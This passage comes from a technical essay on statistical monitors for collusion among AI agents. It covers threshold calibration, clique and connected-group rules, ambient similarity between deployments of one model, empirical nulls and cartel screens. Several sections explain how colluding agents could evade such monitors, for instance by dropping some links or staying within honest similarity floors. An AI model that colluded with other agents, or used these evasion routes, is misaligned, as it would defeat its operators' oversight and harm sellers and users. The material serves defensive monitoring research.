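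Because of Neill's finding, *An expectation-based space-time scan statistic for ZIP-distributed data* (2017) suggests comparing each new maximum with the maxima from earlier real data instead.

### Setting the threshold on honest runs

Conformal calibration turns that suggestion into a guarantee. The monitor runs its whole search on m episodes that the operator believes are honest and records the highest score in each. It sorts these maxima from lowest to highest and uses the one in place

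⌈(1 − α)(m + 1)⌉

as its threshold, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If a new honest episode comes from the same source as the others, its maximum is equally likely to take any place among the m + 1, so it exceeds the threshold with a probability of at most α. No model of honest behaviour is needed, and activity levels, timing and shared tasks are all in the data already.

The baseline's unit has to be a complete episode. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* applies the method to committees of three to eight language-model agents that discuss for four rounds before voting. The monitor can raise an alarm in any round, so each honest discussion contributes only its highest score over the four rounds. For a daily search of 1,200 agents, the unit is a day, which provides only one maximum even though it contains 719,400 pairs.

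A 1% false alarm rate therefore requires at least 99 honest days, because with fewer days the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list. With exactly 99 days, the threshold is the highest maximum from those days. The false alarm rate then averages 1% over many sets of calibration days, but for one set in twenty it is about 3% or more. Undetected collusion on supposedly honest days may also raise the threshold so much that the monitor misses the same collusion in future.

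The guarantee also fails if the agents' work changes. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, the standard threshold exceeded its target false alarm rate when the test episodes used new wordings of the agents' private instructions, because honest agents with such instructions scored higher than expected. Setting the threshold on another wording that was also new to the probe brought the actual rate to 1.0% for a 1% target and 5.6% for a 5% target. A threshold set at 1% on committee discussions gave 2.5% false alarms when the agents reviewed computer code, and one set at 1% on code review gave 4.0% on committee discussions. Recalibrating for a new task requires honest records from that task but no examples of collusion.

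### Searching one half of the records and testing the other

An operator can avoid rerunning the search by splitting the records in half. The monitor searches the first half by any method, picks the most suspicious group, and then tests that group on the second half as if a tip-off had named it. Chance errors that made an honest group stand out in the first half do not carry over to independent records, so a combined z-score of 1.6 is enough for a 5% test. Searching and testing ten agents on the same records requires a z-score of 9.4. If the monitor tests ten groups on the second half instead of one, a Bonferroni correction raises the threshold to only 2.6.

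Splitting the records reduces power because each step has half the evidence. Suppose five of the 1,200 agents collude and have an average score of 3.6 on the full records. Searching all the records for groups of five detects them more than 90% of the time. On half the records, their average score is about 2.5, and the five highest-scoring agents include only about two of them. The test on the second half then detects collusion about two-thirds of the time. A significant result may also lead investigators to three innocent agents, because it means only that the group contains some collusion. If the agents colluded in just one of the halves, the method is likely to miss them.

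Splitting the data is most useful when the search is too slow or irregular to repeat hundreds of times, such as when a person or a language model reads the messages and proposes suspects. Testing on the second half also requires an honest baseline for only a few groups at a moderate threshold, which is much easier to check than a baseline for the extreme scores of a full search.

The operator has to decide how to split the records. If agents 17 and 402 work from the same instructions all month, they will look alike in both halves, and the second test will confirm the false alarm. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* addresses a related problem by scoring each episode with a probe trained only on other scenarios and wordings. A monitor could likewise search the records from one set of tasks and test on those from another. The operator should fix the split in advance, since trying several splits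 and reporting the best result is another search and raises the chance of a false alarm.

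## How flagged pairs become flagged groups

A monitor that tests pairs returns a list of pairs, but an investigator usually wants to know which agents formed a conspiracy. Many detectors therefore build a network by linking the two agents in each flagged pair, then look for groups of linked agents. The rule for forming groups matters as much as the threshold for flagging pairs. With a 1% false-positive rate per pair, one rule can put all 1,200 honest agents in a single false group, another can produce about 287 false trios, and a third usually produces no false groups.

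### Rules for forming groups

The simplest rule puts two agents in the same group, called a connected component, if any chain of flagged pairs joins them. If the monitor flags agents 17 and 402 as a pair, and 402 and 951 as another, all three are in one group even if 17 and 951 have nothing in common. This rule suits a conspiracy that works through go-betweens, but a single falsely flagged pair can merge two unrelated groups.

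One rule is to flag only cliques, which are groups in which every pair is linked. False links rarely form large cliques, but the rule splits a real colluding group whenever the monitor misses one of its pairs. It also fails if the colluding agents don't all deal with one another. If ten agents form a ring and each coordinates only with its two neighbours, their largest clique is a pair.

Other rules look for groups with many links but not necessarily all of them. The score has to reward size as well as the share of possible links, because any single flagged pair already has 100% of its possible links. The traditional densest-subgraph method picks the group with the most links per member. In a population of 1,200 honest agents with 7,194 false links, the whole population has about 6 links per member. A fully linked group of k agents has (k − 1)/2, so a fully linked colluding group needs at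 least 14 members to score higher than the whole population.

Edge surplus is the number of links in a group minus a fixed fraction of the number of possible pairs. With a fraction of one third, a fully linked conspiracy of five agents scores 10 − 10/3 ≈ 6.7. The whole population scores about −233,000, and the best group that chance produces scores only about 4 or 5.

Community detection divides the population into clusters that have more internal links than expected from their members' activity. Ten agents with 12 links each, for example, would have about half a link among themselves by chance. These methods usually assign every agent to some cluster, so they find clusters even when all the links are random. Finding a community is therefore not evidence of collusion until the operator has compared it with the communities found in honest records.

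### The tipping point for connected groups

Suppose all 1,200 agents are honest and the monitor flags each pair independently with a probability of 1%. On average, each agent is then in about 12 falsely flagged pairs out of 1,199. The chance that a given agent is in none is 0.99¹¹⁹⁹, or about six in a million. In more than 99% of searches, the connected-component rule puts all 1,200 agents in one group.

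The size of the flagged groups depends on whether agents average more or less than one false link each. If agents average c false links, following links outward from any one agent reaches about c agents in the first step, about c² in the second, and so on. When c is 0.5, the group averages about 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 agents, including the first. When c is above 1, each step tends to reach more agents than the last, and the group can grow to include a large part of the population. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi described this transition in 1960.

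The size of the large group follows from a short argument. Let S be the share of agents in it. An agent stays outside only if none of its links leads to a member. It has about cS such links on average, so the chance of having none is about e^(−cS), which gives

1 − S = e^(−cS)

For c = 2.4 the solution is S ≈ 0.88. The table shows the typical result for 1,200 honest agents at several false-positive rates.

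| False-positive rate per pair | False links | Links per agent | Largest connected group | Fully linked trios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 72 | 0.12 | 4 | 0.0003 |
| 0.05% | 360 | 0.6 | about 15 | 0.04 |
| 0.1% | 719 | 1.2 | about 350 | 0.3 |
| 0.2% | 1,439 | 2.4 | about 1,050 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 7,194 | 12 | 1,200 | 287 |

Lowering the threshold from a z-score of 3.3 to 2.9 raises the false-positive rate from 0.05% to 0.2%. The number of false links only quadruples, but the largest false group grows from about 15 agents to most of the population.

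The tipping point also falls as the population grows, because it is a false-alarm rate of 1/(N − 1) per pair, where N is the number of agents. That is 0.083% for 1,200 agents and 0.0033% for 30,000. If a monitor keeps the 0.05% rate while its platform grows from 1,200 agents to 30,000, the average number of false links per agent rises from 0.6 to 15, and almost every agent ends up in the same group.

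### False cliques

Requiring every pair in a group to be linked removes most of these false groups. Three agents have three pairs, so the chance that all of them are false links is 0.01³, or one in a million. The 287,280,400 trios therefore produce about 287 false triangles. Four agents have six pairs, and the expected number of false cliques of four is

8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 0.01⁶ ≈ 0.09

For five agents, with ten pairs, it is about 0.0000002.

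An operator can use this to set a more lenient threshold for pairs. The next table gives the rate at which the expected number of false groups is 0.05, which keeps the family-wise error rate at 5% or less. The last column gives the chance of flagging at least one group inside a conspiracy of five, assuming colluding pairs have an average z-score of 3.6 and all pair scores are independent.

| What the monitor reports | Rate allowed per pair | z-score needed per pair | Chance of catching five colluders |
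|---|---|---|---|
| Any flagged pair | 0.000007% | 5.3 | 39% |
| Fully linked trios | 0.056% | 3.3 | 86% |
| Fully linked foursomes | 0.91% | 2.4 | 86% |
| Fully linked groups of five | 3.5% | 1.8 | 69% |

With the same evidence and overall error rate, reporting trios or foursomes more than doubles the chance of catching the conspiracy. Requiring all five agents to be linked is less effective because a search that misses any one of the ten pairs misses the whole group.

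Turning scores into links also discards information, because a pair that barely passes the threshold counts as much as one far above it. If the monitor instead added up the ten pair scores in every group of five, the conspiracy would have a combined z-score of about 11.4, far above the 7.8 needed for a search of all groups of five, and the monitor would almost never miss it. But scoring all those groups would take months, while a computer can find the cliques in a sparse network almost immediately.

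The clique rule is very sensitive to errors in the false-positive rate. The expected number of false foursomes is proportional to the sixth power of that rate, so it rises from 0.09 to 5.5 if the true rate is 2% instead of 1%, and to about 1,340 if the true rate is 5%.

### When false links cluster

An even larger error can occur when the average rate is correct but the false links are concentrated among similar agents. Honest agents may be similar because they share a model, task, data source or owner.

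Suppose the 1,200 agents work in 120 teams of ten. The monitor flags half of the 5,400 pairs within teams, because teammates do similar work, and about 0.63% of the 714,000 pairs across teams. This still produces 7,194 false links, an average rate of 1%. Each team has 210 possible foursomes, and each of those has a (1/2)⁶ chance of being fully linked. Over all the teams, that makes

120 × 210 / 64 ≈ 394 false foursomes

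instead of 0.09. There are also about 1,800 false trios within teams and 30 false cliques of five. An operator who measured only the overall false-positive rate would see no difference between this population and one with independent links.

The operator can use a stricter threshold for flagging teammates, if the records identify them, or test the whole search on records from honest agents that keep the teams together.

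### Collusion rings among human reviewers

Academic peer review gives an idea of how strongly honest links cluster. At many computer science conferences, authors also serve as reviewers. Before the organisers assign papers, each reviewer bids on the ones they would like to review. Members of a collusion ring bid on one another's papers so that they can review them favourably.

Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, tested whether bids and authorship records are enough to reveal such rings. They used two datasets:

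- AAMAS contains real bids from a 2021 conference on autonomous agents, with 526 papers and 596 reviewers, 398 of whom were also authors. Authorship was missing from the data, so the researchers chose three people with a declared conflict of interest on each paper and treated them as its authors.
- S2ORC contains 2,446 real papers and 2,483 reviewers, 984 of them authors. The bids are synthetic, designed to match statistics from a large machine-learning conference in 2016.

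The study treats all the original bids as honest. For AAMAS, the reason is that colluders would probably have used their right to keep their bids out of the data.

A link runs from one reviewer to another if the first bid on at least one of the second's papers. The density of a group is the share of possible one-way links that are present, so a pair has 100% density if each bid on the other's work. Jecmen and colleagues counted the groups of authors at each size and density. The search had a 24-hour limit, so some of the larger counts may be too low.

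| Dataset and minimum density | 2 members | 4 members | 6 members | 8 members | 10 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAMAS, 100% | 1,113 | 455 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| AAMAS, 90% | 1,113 | 3,608 | 1,412 | 881 | 12 |
| AAMAS, 80% | 1,113 | 16,000 | 71,000 | 500,000 | 300,000 |
| S2ORC, 100% | 1,652 | 1,234 | 520 | 54 | 0 |
| S2ORC, 90% | 1,652 | 4,225 | 4,679 | 9,596 | 4,597 |
| S2ORC, 80% | 1,652 | 12,000 | 53,000 | 340,000 | 150,000 |

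The 398 authors in AAMAS form 79,003 pairs, and 1,113 of them (1.4%) have links in both directions, close to the 1% in the running example. If those two-way links were placed at random, they would form about 29 fully linked trios and 0.008 fully linked foursomes on average. The real bids contain 885 trios and 455 foursomes. Some of this clustering occurs because a single bid on a paper with three authors creates three links. The rest is probably because people who work on the same subject want to read one another's papers.

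Fewer honest groups score high on a stricter measure of density. Jecmen and colleagues also measured the share of a group's papers that its members bid on, leaving out papers on which they had a conflict of interest. Only 57 pairs in AAMAS and 349 in S2ORC reach 100%. But within 24 hours they could count only groups of up to five in AAMAS and four in S2ORC, because they had no efficient way to rule out groups without checking each one.

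### How well the detectors found the rings

To test detection, Jecmen and colleagues picked 2 to 34 authors at random and added links among them until the group reached a given density. They repeated this 50 times for each combination of size and density. The main detectors were the traditional densest-subgraph method, a search based on edge surplus, and TellTail, an algorithm that had detected fake followers on Twitter. TellTail compares a group's number of links with the number expected if links were rewired at random, and estimates how extreme the excess is. The researchers also tested a fraud detector designed for online reviews.

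The measure of success was overlap, the number of people in both the real ring and the group the detector named, divided by the number in either. A detector that names ten people, five of them from a ring of ten, has an overlap of 5/15, or 33%. When ten colluders bid on all of one another's papers, the highest average overlap any detector reached on either dataset was 31%.

Some of these rings were denser than any honest group of their size. AAMAS has no fully linked honest group with more than six members, yet every detector failed on fully linked rings of eight to twelve. TellTail's average overlap was 3% for rings of twelve and 85% for rings of fourteen. When only 60% of the possible links were present, its average overlap was 4% or less even for rings of 34. In S2ORC, the largest fully linked honest group has nine members, and rings of ten to twelve usually escaped detection.

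The densest-subgraph method shows why this can happen. On S2ORC, its overlap was 5% for fully linked rings of 26 and 89% for rings of 28. A fully linked ring of k members has k − 1 links per member, with each direction counted as a separate link. The jump therefore suggests that the honest data contained a large group with about 26 links per member, which the method returned instead of any smaller ring. On AAMAS, its overlap never exceeded 10%.

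More searching can make the result worse if the score favours the wrong groups. When Jecmen and colleagues ran the edge-surplus search from ten additional random starting points, it often found groups with a higher score but less overlap with the real ring.

A program that looked for the largest clique would probably have found a fully linked ring of ten in AAMAS, since no honest clique is that large. But the colluders could avoid this by leaving out a tenth of their links. They would then resemble at least 12 honest groups in AAMAS and 4,597 in S2ORC, and no detector could tell them apart by size and density alone.

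In settings where all the detectors failed, colluders were assigned to as many as 30% of the ring's papers in AAMAS and 24% in S2ORC. In those settings, up to 54% of colluders in AAMAS and 35% in S2ORC had at least one paper reviewed by another member of the ring.

These results cover popular algorithms that use only bids and authorship. Jecmen and colleagues recommend adding other evidence, such as whether a reviewer's past work resembles the paper they bid on. AI agents leave much richer records than bids, so the 31% is not an estimate for them. But it shows that a detector that works on one kind of fraud can fail on another, even when the colluding group is unusually dense.

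### A small change in the false-alarm budget

*Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) measured how often honest reviewers form loops of bids in a simulated conference with 6,000 submissions and 9,000 reviewers. About 6.8% were in a loop of two, meaning that they and another reviewer had bid on each other's papers. Including loops of three raised the share to about 11.8%, and adding loops of four raised it to 18.0%.

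These base rates cause a sudden change in accuracy. Xing and Brian report F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector. Against colluding pairs that did not try to hide, the best F1 was 0.156 when the detector could flag 5% of honest reviewers and 0.567 when it could flag 10%.

The jump occurs because 6.8% lies between the two budgets. Flagging everyone in a loop of two would exceed the 5% budget, so under that budget the detector must require more than one loop and misses most colluders, who often have only one. With a 10% budget it can flag everyone who has a loop, but that still includes about 580 honest reviewers if 5% of the pool colludes. An operator whose score takes only a few values, such as a count of loops or cliques, should therefore check several error budgets before deciding that a detector doesn't work.

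### Cliques that are hard to find

A computer may be unable to find a colluding group in a reasonable time, even if the group is unmistakable once someone points to it. The standard example is the planted clique problem. It begins with a network in which each pair of agents is linked with a probability of one half. Some agents are then chosen and all linked to one another, and the task is to find them.

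Half of all honest pairs may sound like far too many to flag, but it could happen if the evidence is a simple yes or no, such as whether two agents ever opened the same file. Among 1,200 honest agents, the expected number of cliques of size k is

(1,200 choose k) × (1/2)^(k(k−1)/2)

The expected number of cliques with k members is about 270 for k = 15, 0.6 for k = 16 and 0.0006 for k = 17. The largest clique that arises by chance therefore has about 15 members. A clique of 20 would be overwhelming evidence that the links were not random, since the expected number of that size is about 10⁻¹⁴.

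Known fast algorithms reliably find a planted clique only when it has roughly √N members or more, which is about 35 for 1,200 agents. A smaller clique barely changes how many links each member has. An honest agent has about 600 links, with a standard deviation of about 17. Joining a clique of 20 adds about 10, because the agent would have been linked to half of the other members anyway. Joining a clique of 35 adds about 17, or one standard deviation. That is still too little to identify any single member, but algorithms that compare all the agents' links at once can combine the small differences. Many computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm can find cliques much smaller than √N, although nobody has proved it.

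A slow search can find smaller cliques. The network of 1,200 agents contains about 1.1 trillion cliques of all sizes, and a computer that listed a million a second would finish in about 13 days. Better programs skip groups that cannot lead to a large clique and may be much faster. But the work grows quickly with the population, and the same listing for 30,000 agents would take more than a trillion years. The largest chance clique in that larger network has about 24 members, while the fast methods need a clique of about 173.

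Repeating a 13-day search on 999 shuffled copies of the records, to get a fair baseline, would take about 35 years. An operator would therefore probably use a faster method that misses some cliques, both on the real records and on the shuffled copies. If that search finds nothing, the operator has learned little about whether there are conspiracies of 16 to 35 agents.

The difficulty largely disappears if the evidence is a matter of degree. Suppose 20 agents collude and their pairs have an average z-score of 2.3. At a threshold of 2.3, the monitor flags about half of the 190 colluding pairs but only 1% of honest ones. Two colluding agents then share an average of four or five flagged partners, compared with about 0.12 for two honest agents whose false links are independent. A program can count shared partners for all 719,400 pairs in seconds. But honest teammates would also share many flagged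 partners, so the operator would still need a baseline that keeps honest teams together.

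## When honest agents behave alike

Teammates who share a task are one example of ambient dependence, which is similarity between honest agents that comes from shared models, tasks, data or owners. A shared place can also produce it. Murtuza found that the front page of the German wiki dominated his network statistics. The agents vandalised that page and a moderator restored it at least nine times.

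Bonferroni and the other corrections limit false alarms from sampling error, where two unrelated agents look alike by chance in a limited set of records. Collecting more records reduces sampling error but not ambient dependence, because the agents really are alike. A test can then be correct to reject the hypothesis that two agents behave independently, but this doesn't show that they are colluding.

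### Two deployments of one model

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, measured this similarity among language models in a simulated auction where the highest bid won. They made 60 agents by giving three different prompts to each of 20 models from 19 developers. Every agent bid on 200 orders at each of five sampling temperatures, which control how random a model's output is.

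Two honest agents may both bid more for a large order, so their raw bids can rise and fall together. Xu and colleagues therefore predicted each agent's bids from the orders' features and compared only the residuals, which are the differences between the actual and predicted bids. A correlation of 1 means two agents' residuals move in exact proportion, and 0 means no linear relation. The table gives the average correlations at a temperature of 0.3.

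| What the prediction uses | Same model, different prompts | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Two of six order features | +0.110 | +0.023 |
| All six features | +0.059 | +0.000 |
| All six, with squares and interactions | +0.053 | +0.0001 |

About half of the similarity between deployments of one model disappears when the prediction uses more information about the order. The rest remains even under the strictest version of the prediction, with a 95% interval of 0.030 to 0.078. Overfitting cannot explain this remaining similarity, because that version predicts each bid from a fit to other bids.

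The correlation differed widely by developer, from +0.17 down to −0.05. It also fell as the temperature rose, from +0.070 at temperature zero to about zero at 1.0 and above. An operator could reduce ambient dependence by raising the temperature, but the bids would be more erratic. The 20 models include older and smaller ones such as Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and current systems may differ.

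Using different models does not always make agents independent. Xu and colleagues contrast their result with a study by Spiro, in which the forecasting errors of independently developed models were correlated at 0.77 to 0.78. Their explanation is that forecasting questions have a right answer that all good models approach, while bidding leaves more room for each model's own strategy.

### From a correlation of 0.053 to 370,000 flagged pairs

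Nobody would notice a correlation of 0.053 in a single pair. But suppose that all 1,200 agents run on one model, that all of them are honest, and that every pair has this correlation. After n independent rounds, the average z-score of a pair is about

0.053 × √n

A search of all pairs flags any pair with a z-score above 5.3, the Bonferroni threshold. The average honest pair reaches that threshold after 10,000 rounds, when √n is 100.

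| Shared rounds | Average z-score of an honest pair | Honest pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.7 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 1.7 | 120 |
| 5,000 | 3.7 | 46,000 |
| 10,000 | 5.3 | 370,000 |
| 20,000 | 7.5 | 710,000 |

If the agents were independent, the expected number of false flags would be 0.05 in every row. At a correlation of 0.17, the highest in the experiment, half of the pairs would exceed the threshold after only about 940 rounds.

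Larger honest groups trigger false alarms sooner, because a score that adds up the evidence from many pairs also adds up their harmless similarity. A group of ten has 45 pairs, so its combined z-score after n rounds averages √45 × 0.053 × √n. A typical honest group of ten exceeds its threshold of 10.5 after about 870 rounds.

If every honest pair were equally similar, the operator could subtract 0.053 and test for any correlation beyond it. More data would still help, but a colluding pair with a correlation of 0.106 would need 10,000 rounds on average to reach the bar, compared with 2,500 if honest agents were independent.

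The harder problem is that some honest pairs are more strongly correlated than others. Suppose their true correlations follow a bell curve with mean 0.053 and standard deviation 0.05. To keep the family-wise error rate at 5%, the monitor can flag only pairs with a measured correlation above 0.365 after 1,000 rounds, or above 0.322 after 10,000. More data could not lower the threshold below 0.316, because the true correlations would still differ between honest pairs.

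### A market with very similar bidders

Xu and colleagues looked for such a floor in a real market. On the Ethereum blockchain, companies called builders assemble blocks of transactions and bid to have their block added to the chain. The study covers 24 days, 77,684 bids and 39 builders. Public information left 44.5% of the variance between bidders unexplained, and the researchers looked for correlations in that unexplained part.

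To hold its false-positive rate at 5% per pair, a screen must set its threshold at the 95th percentile of honest pairs. Xu and colleagues count every lawful or unattributed pair as honest, so this group could include undetected colluders. Among pairs that had met in at least 1,000 auctions, the 95th percentile was +0.909. In shuffled records it was +0.050, so sampling error explains very little of the similarity.

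Longer observation barely changed this. Xu and colleagues took 55 pairs with at least 3,000 auctions in common and compared results from 100 of those auctions with results from 3,000. The 95th percentile fell from 0.153 to 0.028 in shuffled records, but only from 0.910 to 0.893 in the real ones.

Some of the similarity is lawful, because one operator may bid under several identities. One operator in the data had six, and the median correlation between identities of the same operator was +0.906. Five pairs of identities had correlations of up to +0.992 and rarely took the lead from each other. A collusion screen would flag these pairs first, even though each pair belonged to a single operator.

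The researchers tried to clean the data by removing pairs known to share an operator. The paper gives the resulting floor as +0.81 in one passage and +0.905 in another, and does not reconcile the two. When the researchers also removed pairs that submitted bids at about the same time, the floor fell to +0.50. This step assumes that bidders who submit together share infrastructure. If some of them are real competitors, +0.50 is too low.

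Another attempted fix subtracted the five strongest patterns shared across many builders' bids, which accounted for 85.8% of the variance. Afterwards, the 95th percentile of the real correlations was still +0.825, while the 95th percentile in shuffled records had roughly doubled, from 0.114 to 0.233. The adjustment therefore added noise and left most of the similarity in place.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the floor of +0.50 to +0.81 is 20 to 32 times the family-wise threshold that sampling error alone would require. That ratio uses a theoretical threshold of 0.0255 for 20,000 rounds, but the data contain only 5,408 auctions. Shuffling the actual records gives a threshold of 0.0875. The floor is about 6 to 9 times that, so sampling error is still the smaller problem.

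The size of the floor may not carry over to AI agents. Block builders do not run language models, and Xu and colleagues say they connect the two halves of their study only by argument, not by measurement. The operator labels also cover only 9 of the 39 builders in the 24-day data. For a monitor, the most important finding is that honest pairs in a working market can differ so much that longer observation hardly helps.

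Xu and colleagues prove that an operator can't avoid the problem by checking each agent separately when collusion changes only how the agents' bids relate to one another. Each agent's own record then looks exactly like an honest one, so a test with a 5% false alarm rate catches the collusion only 5% of the time. The seller still loses money. For example, if two bids are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, the higher one averages 2/3 when they are independent and 1/2 when they are always identical.

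### Setting the threshold above the honest pairs

The most direct response is to set the threshold using records from honest agents, as conformal calibration does. The monitor then misses any collusion that looks no stronger than ordinary similarity. Xu and colleagues estimate that a coalition of five builders could take 4.6% of the sellers' revenue without exceeding a floor of +0.50, and 10.6% at a floor of +0.905.

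Those floors also allow a 5% false-positive rate per pair, which would mean about 36,000 false flags among 1,200 honest agents. The threshold would have to be at least +0.973 to flag none of the 164 pairs that the researchers scored in the Ethereum data.

### Efron's empirical null

An operator without a separate honest sample can estimate the honest baseline from the scores under test. Bradley Efron introduced this method, called the empirical null, for studies that test thousands of genes at once. It assumes that most cases are honest and that they produce nearly all the scores near the histogram's peak. In *Size, power and false discovery rates*, Efron (2007) fits a parabola to the logarithm of the histogram around its peak, because the logarithm of a bell curve is a parabola. The parabola's position and width give the honest average and standard deviation, which the monitor uses to recalculate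 every z-score.

In the fleet of 1,200 similar agents, the distribution of z-scores after 10,000 rounds would peak at 5.3 instead of 0. An honest pair with a z-score of 5.3 would get a new score of 0, and the threshold would move to 10.6 on the old scale.

Efron's examples show that the choice of baseline can matter a lot. In a study of 7,680 genes in people with and without HIV, the peak had a standard deviation of about 0.75 instead of 1. With the fitted curve, 151 genes had an estimated chance below 20% of being false leads, but only 20 of them did with the standard curve. In other studies, unrecorded differences between patients make the peak wider than the standard curve. Efron points out that shuffling cannot detect this effect.

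The method can miss collusion when too many pairs of agents are colluding. Efron's fit is nearly unbiased if at least 90% of pairs are honest. Among 1,200 agents, a single conspiracy can have 379 members without its pairs exceeding 10% of the total. With 700 members, its pairs make up 34%, and the monitor may treat part of the collusion as normal behaviour.

The fitted curve may also be wrong at the extremes, where the threshold lies. *Solving the Empirical Bayes Normal Means Problem with Correlated Noise* (2018) found that correlation among scores can add many moderately high scores without adding many extreme ones. A bell curve fitted to the middle then makes the threshold too strict. If the fitted standard deviation is 1.6, the threshold rises from 5.3 to 8.4, and the monitor needs about 2.2 times as many observations to catch a colluding pair 90% of the time.

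Small errors in the fit also matter, according to *Estimating the Null and the Proportion of non-Null effects*. In one set of protein data, *Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing Using Internal Negative Controls with An Application to Proteomics* (2023) got 102 findings with one fitted curve and 240 with another. Its own method instead takes the baseline from negative controls, cases known in advance to have no effect. For a collusion monitor, these could be agents that did the same work in sealed environments. The operator would have to be sure that these agents were isolated, since the agents in the Hugging Face attack were also supposed to be.

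Newer methods relax some of Efron's assumptions. *Conformalized Multiple Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors* (2025) requires honest scores to be symmetric around a centre but not to follow a bell curve. It still calls dependence "a formidable challenge". *Revisiting dependence in multiple testing* (2026) estimates the distribution of honest scores without modelling how they depend on one another, and its guarantee is asymptotic.

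An operator also has to decide which pairs belong in the same baseline. Efron (2008), in *Rejoinder*, notes that the right baseline does not always include every case the investigator has. Suppose half of the 1,200 agents run on one model and half on another, with a correlation of 0.053 between honest agents on the same model and none across models. After 10,000 rounds, same-model pairs need a bar of 10.6 and cross-model pairs only 5.3. A colluding cross-model pair with a correlation of 0.08 would almost always pass the lower bar, but would pass the higher one in only about 1 in 200 searches.

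### Subtracting what all the agents share

Regression on the features of a task, as in the auction experiment, removes only the similarity that those features explain. A monitor can instead compare each pair with other agents doing the same work. Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, do this with agents' activations, which they translate into a weighted list of words that the model is disposed to say. For each word, their method calculates

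how strongly the pair shares it − how strongly the two members share it with outsiders, on average

and counts negative results as zero. If the task puts a word such as "budget" into every agent's activations equally, the word cancels out.

Molinari and Bettineschi tested the method on runs with four agents. They report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen run with collusion scores higher than a randomly chosen honest run. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the agents had the same role, the method's average AUROC over four models was 0.921, compared with 0.993 for a probe trained on labelled examples of collusion. When the agents had different roles, such as a developer and three reviewers, the method's average fell to 0.519. Honest reviewers share concepts that they do not share with the developer, and the method wrongly counts this as a private connection. The monitor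 also had only one observation per agent in those runs, which probably contributed to the fall.

The subtraction also removes evidence of widespread collusion. If 700 of the 1,200 agents collude, then for any colluding pair, 698 of the other 1,198 agents are also colluding, and the subtraction would cancel about 58% of what the pair shares because of the collusion.

A monitor should also discount similarity that comes from shared instructions. When *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* gave every agent the same invitation to collude and let each decide whether to accept, its probe caught only 45% of the attempts at a 1% false alarm rate.

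A monitor that can re-run agents can also test whether they share a private code. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) describes a test that rewords a message without changing its meaning, then compares how much the partner's action changes with how much an uninvolved agent's action changes. In a simulated market, the difference was between 0.48 and 0.59 when the agents had a private code and between −0.10 and −0.01 when they did not. Similar habits should not raise this difference much if the uninvolved agent has them too. But the method misses codes carried by a message's meaning and agents that collude because of shared incentives.

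### Tests that honest bidders pass

Economists who study rigged auctions have developed tests that don't require honest bidders to be independent. *Data Driven Regulation* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2019) defines a safe test as one that competitive bidders always pass, though other bidders may pass it too. *Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) uses a version for large samples, in which a competitive firm's chance of failing approaches zero as the data grow.

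One such test comes from Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*. In these auctions, firms offer to do a job and the lowest bid wins. Suppose a firm won 30% of its auctions and would still have won all of them if it had bid 2% more. It could have earned more without losing any work, so its bids make little sense for a firm that competes. The firm fails if

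share won < 1.02 × share it would have won with bids 2% higher − a small margin

Here the right-hand side is 30.6% minus the margin, so the firm fails at any margin below 0.6 percentage points. Ortner and colleagues describe this pattern in about 400 auctions held by the Japanese city of Tsuchiura between 2007 and 2009. In those auctions, close losing bids were rare, and earlier work had found evidence of collusion.

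The test compares a firm's bids with what would have been profitable for that firm, so two honest firms can bid alike without failing, even if their costs are correlated and they know a lot about each other. The false alarm rate of such tests falls exponentially with the number of auctions, whereas a test for correlated bids raises more false alarms as data accumulate. Ortner and colleagues note that the usual correlation test is safe only if firms' costs are independent after accounting for observable differences. Deployments of the same model may violate the equivalent condition.

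Investigators can sometimes rule out innocent explanations by choosing which auctions to examine. Firms that take turns winning may be a cartel, or each may bid less eagerly while it is busy with its last contract. Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues (2022) distinguish these explanations by looking at auctions in which the winning and losing bids were very close. If firms compete, those that narrowly win should be no less busy than those that narrowly lose.

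Such a test is harder to design for AI agents. A bidding agent has profits to compare, but it is often unclear what a coding agent would do if it were acting only on its own task. Language models also make honest mistakes that cost them money. The operator could allow for the usual size of these mistakes, but the test may then fail to detect collusion. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, coordinated bidders passed up no more profit than honest bidders whose bids were equally erratic.

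Safe tests keep false alarms low by letting many colluders pass. Ortner and colleagues prove that a cartel that survives such a test will adapt until it passes with high probability. The test can still help, because adapting may reduce profits so much that the cartel breaks up. A field study by Kawai and Nakabayashi suggests that cartels do not always break up. Firms passed a bid-rigging test after an intervention directed at them, but the evidence indicated that they were still colluding and hiding it.

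### Counting independent decision-makers

Xu and colleagues know of no behavioural statistic that separates a conspiracy from one operator with several lawful identities. They propose that regulators count the independent decision-makers in a market instead of accusing groups. Their measure is the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares. They define a bidder's share as how often it held the leading bid. An index of 1 means one bidder always leads, and ten equal bidders give 0.1.

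On one day of Ethereum data, 40 bidding identities had an index of 0.0655, about the same as 15 equal bidders. Grouping the identities by known operator left 23 bidders and raised the index to 0.2277, the same as between four and five equal bidders. Adding groups based on similar bidding raised it to 0.2782.

Similar bidding is a useful clue to common ownership, but counting operators by similarity alone is unreliable. A correlation threshold of 0.80 found 95.8% of the known same-operator pairs but also flagged 5.4% of the other pairs. At 0.90, the grouping split one operator's five identities and merged two separately labelled operators. Grouping by similarity alone raised the index by 42% to 143%, depending on the settings.

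An operator can make a related calculation for a fleet of agents. If N agents have a correlation of ρ with one another, the average of their residuals varies as much as the average of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent agents. For 1,200 agents with a correlation of 0.053, that is about 19, and a fleet of 30,000 would also count as about 19. An operator who relies on agents to check one another's work could respond by adding a different model, without accusing any agent of collusion.

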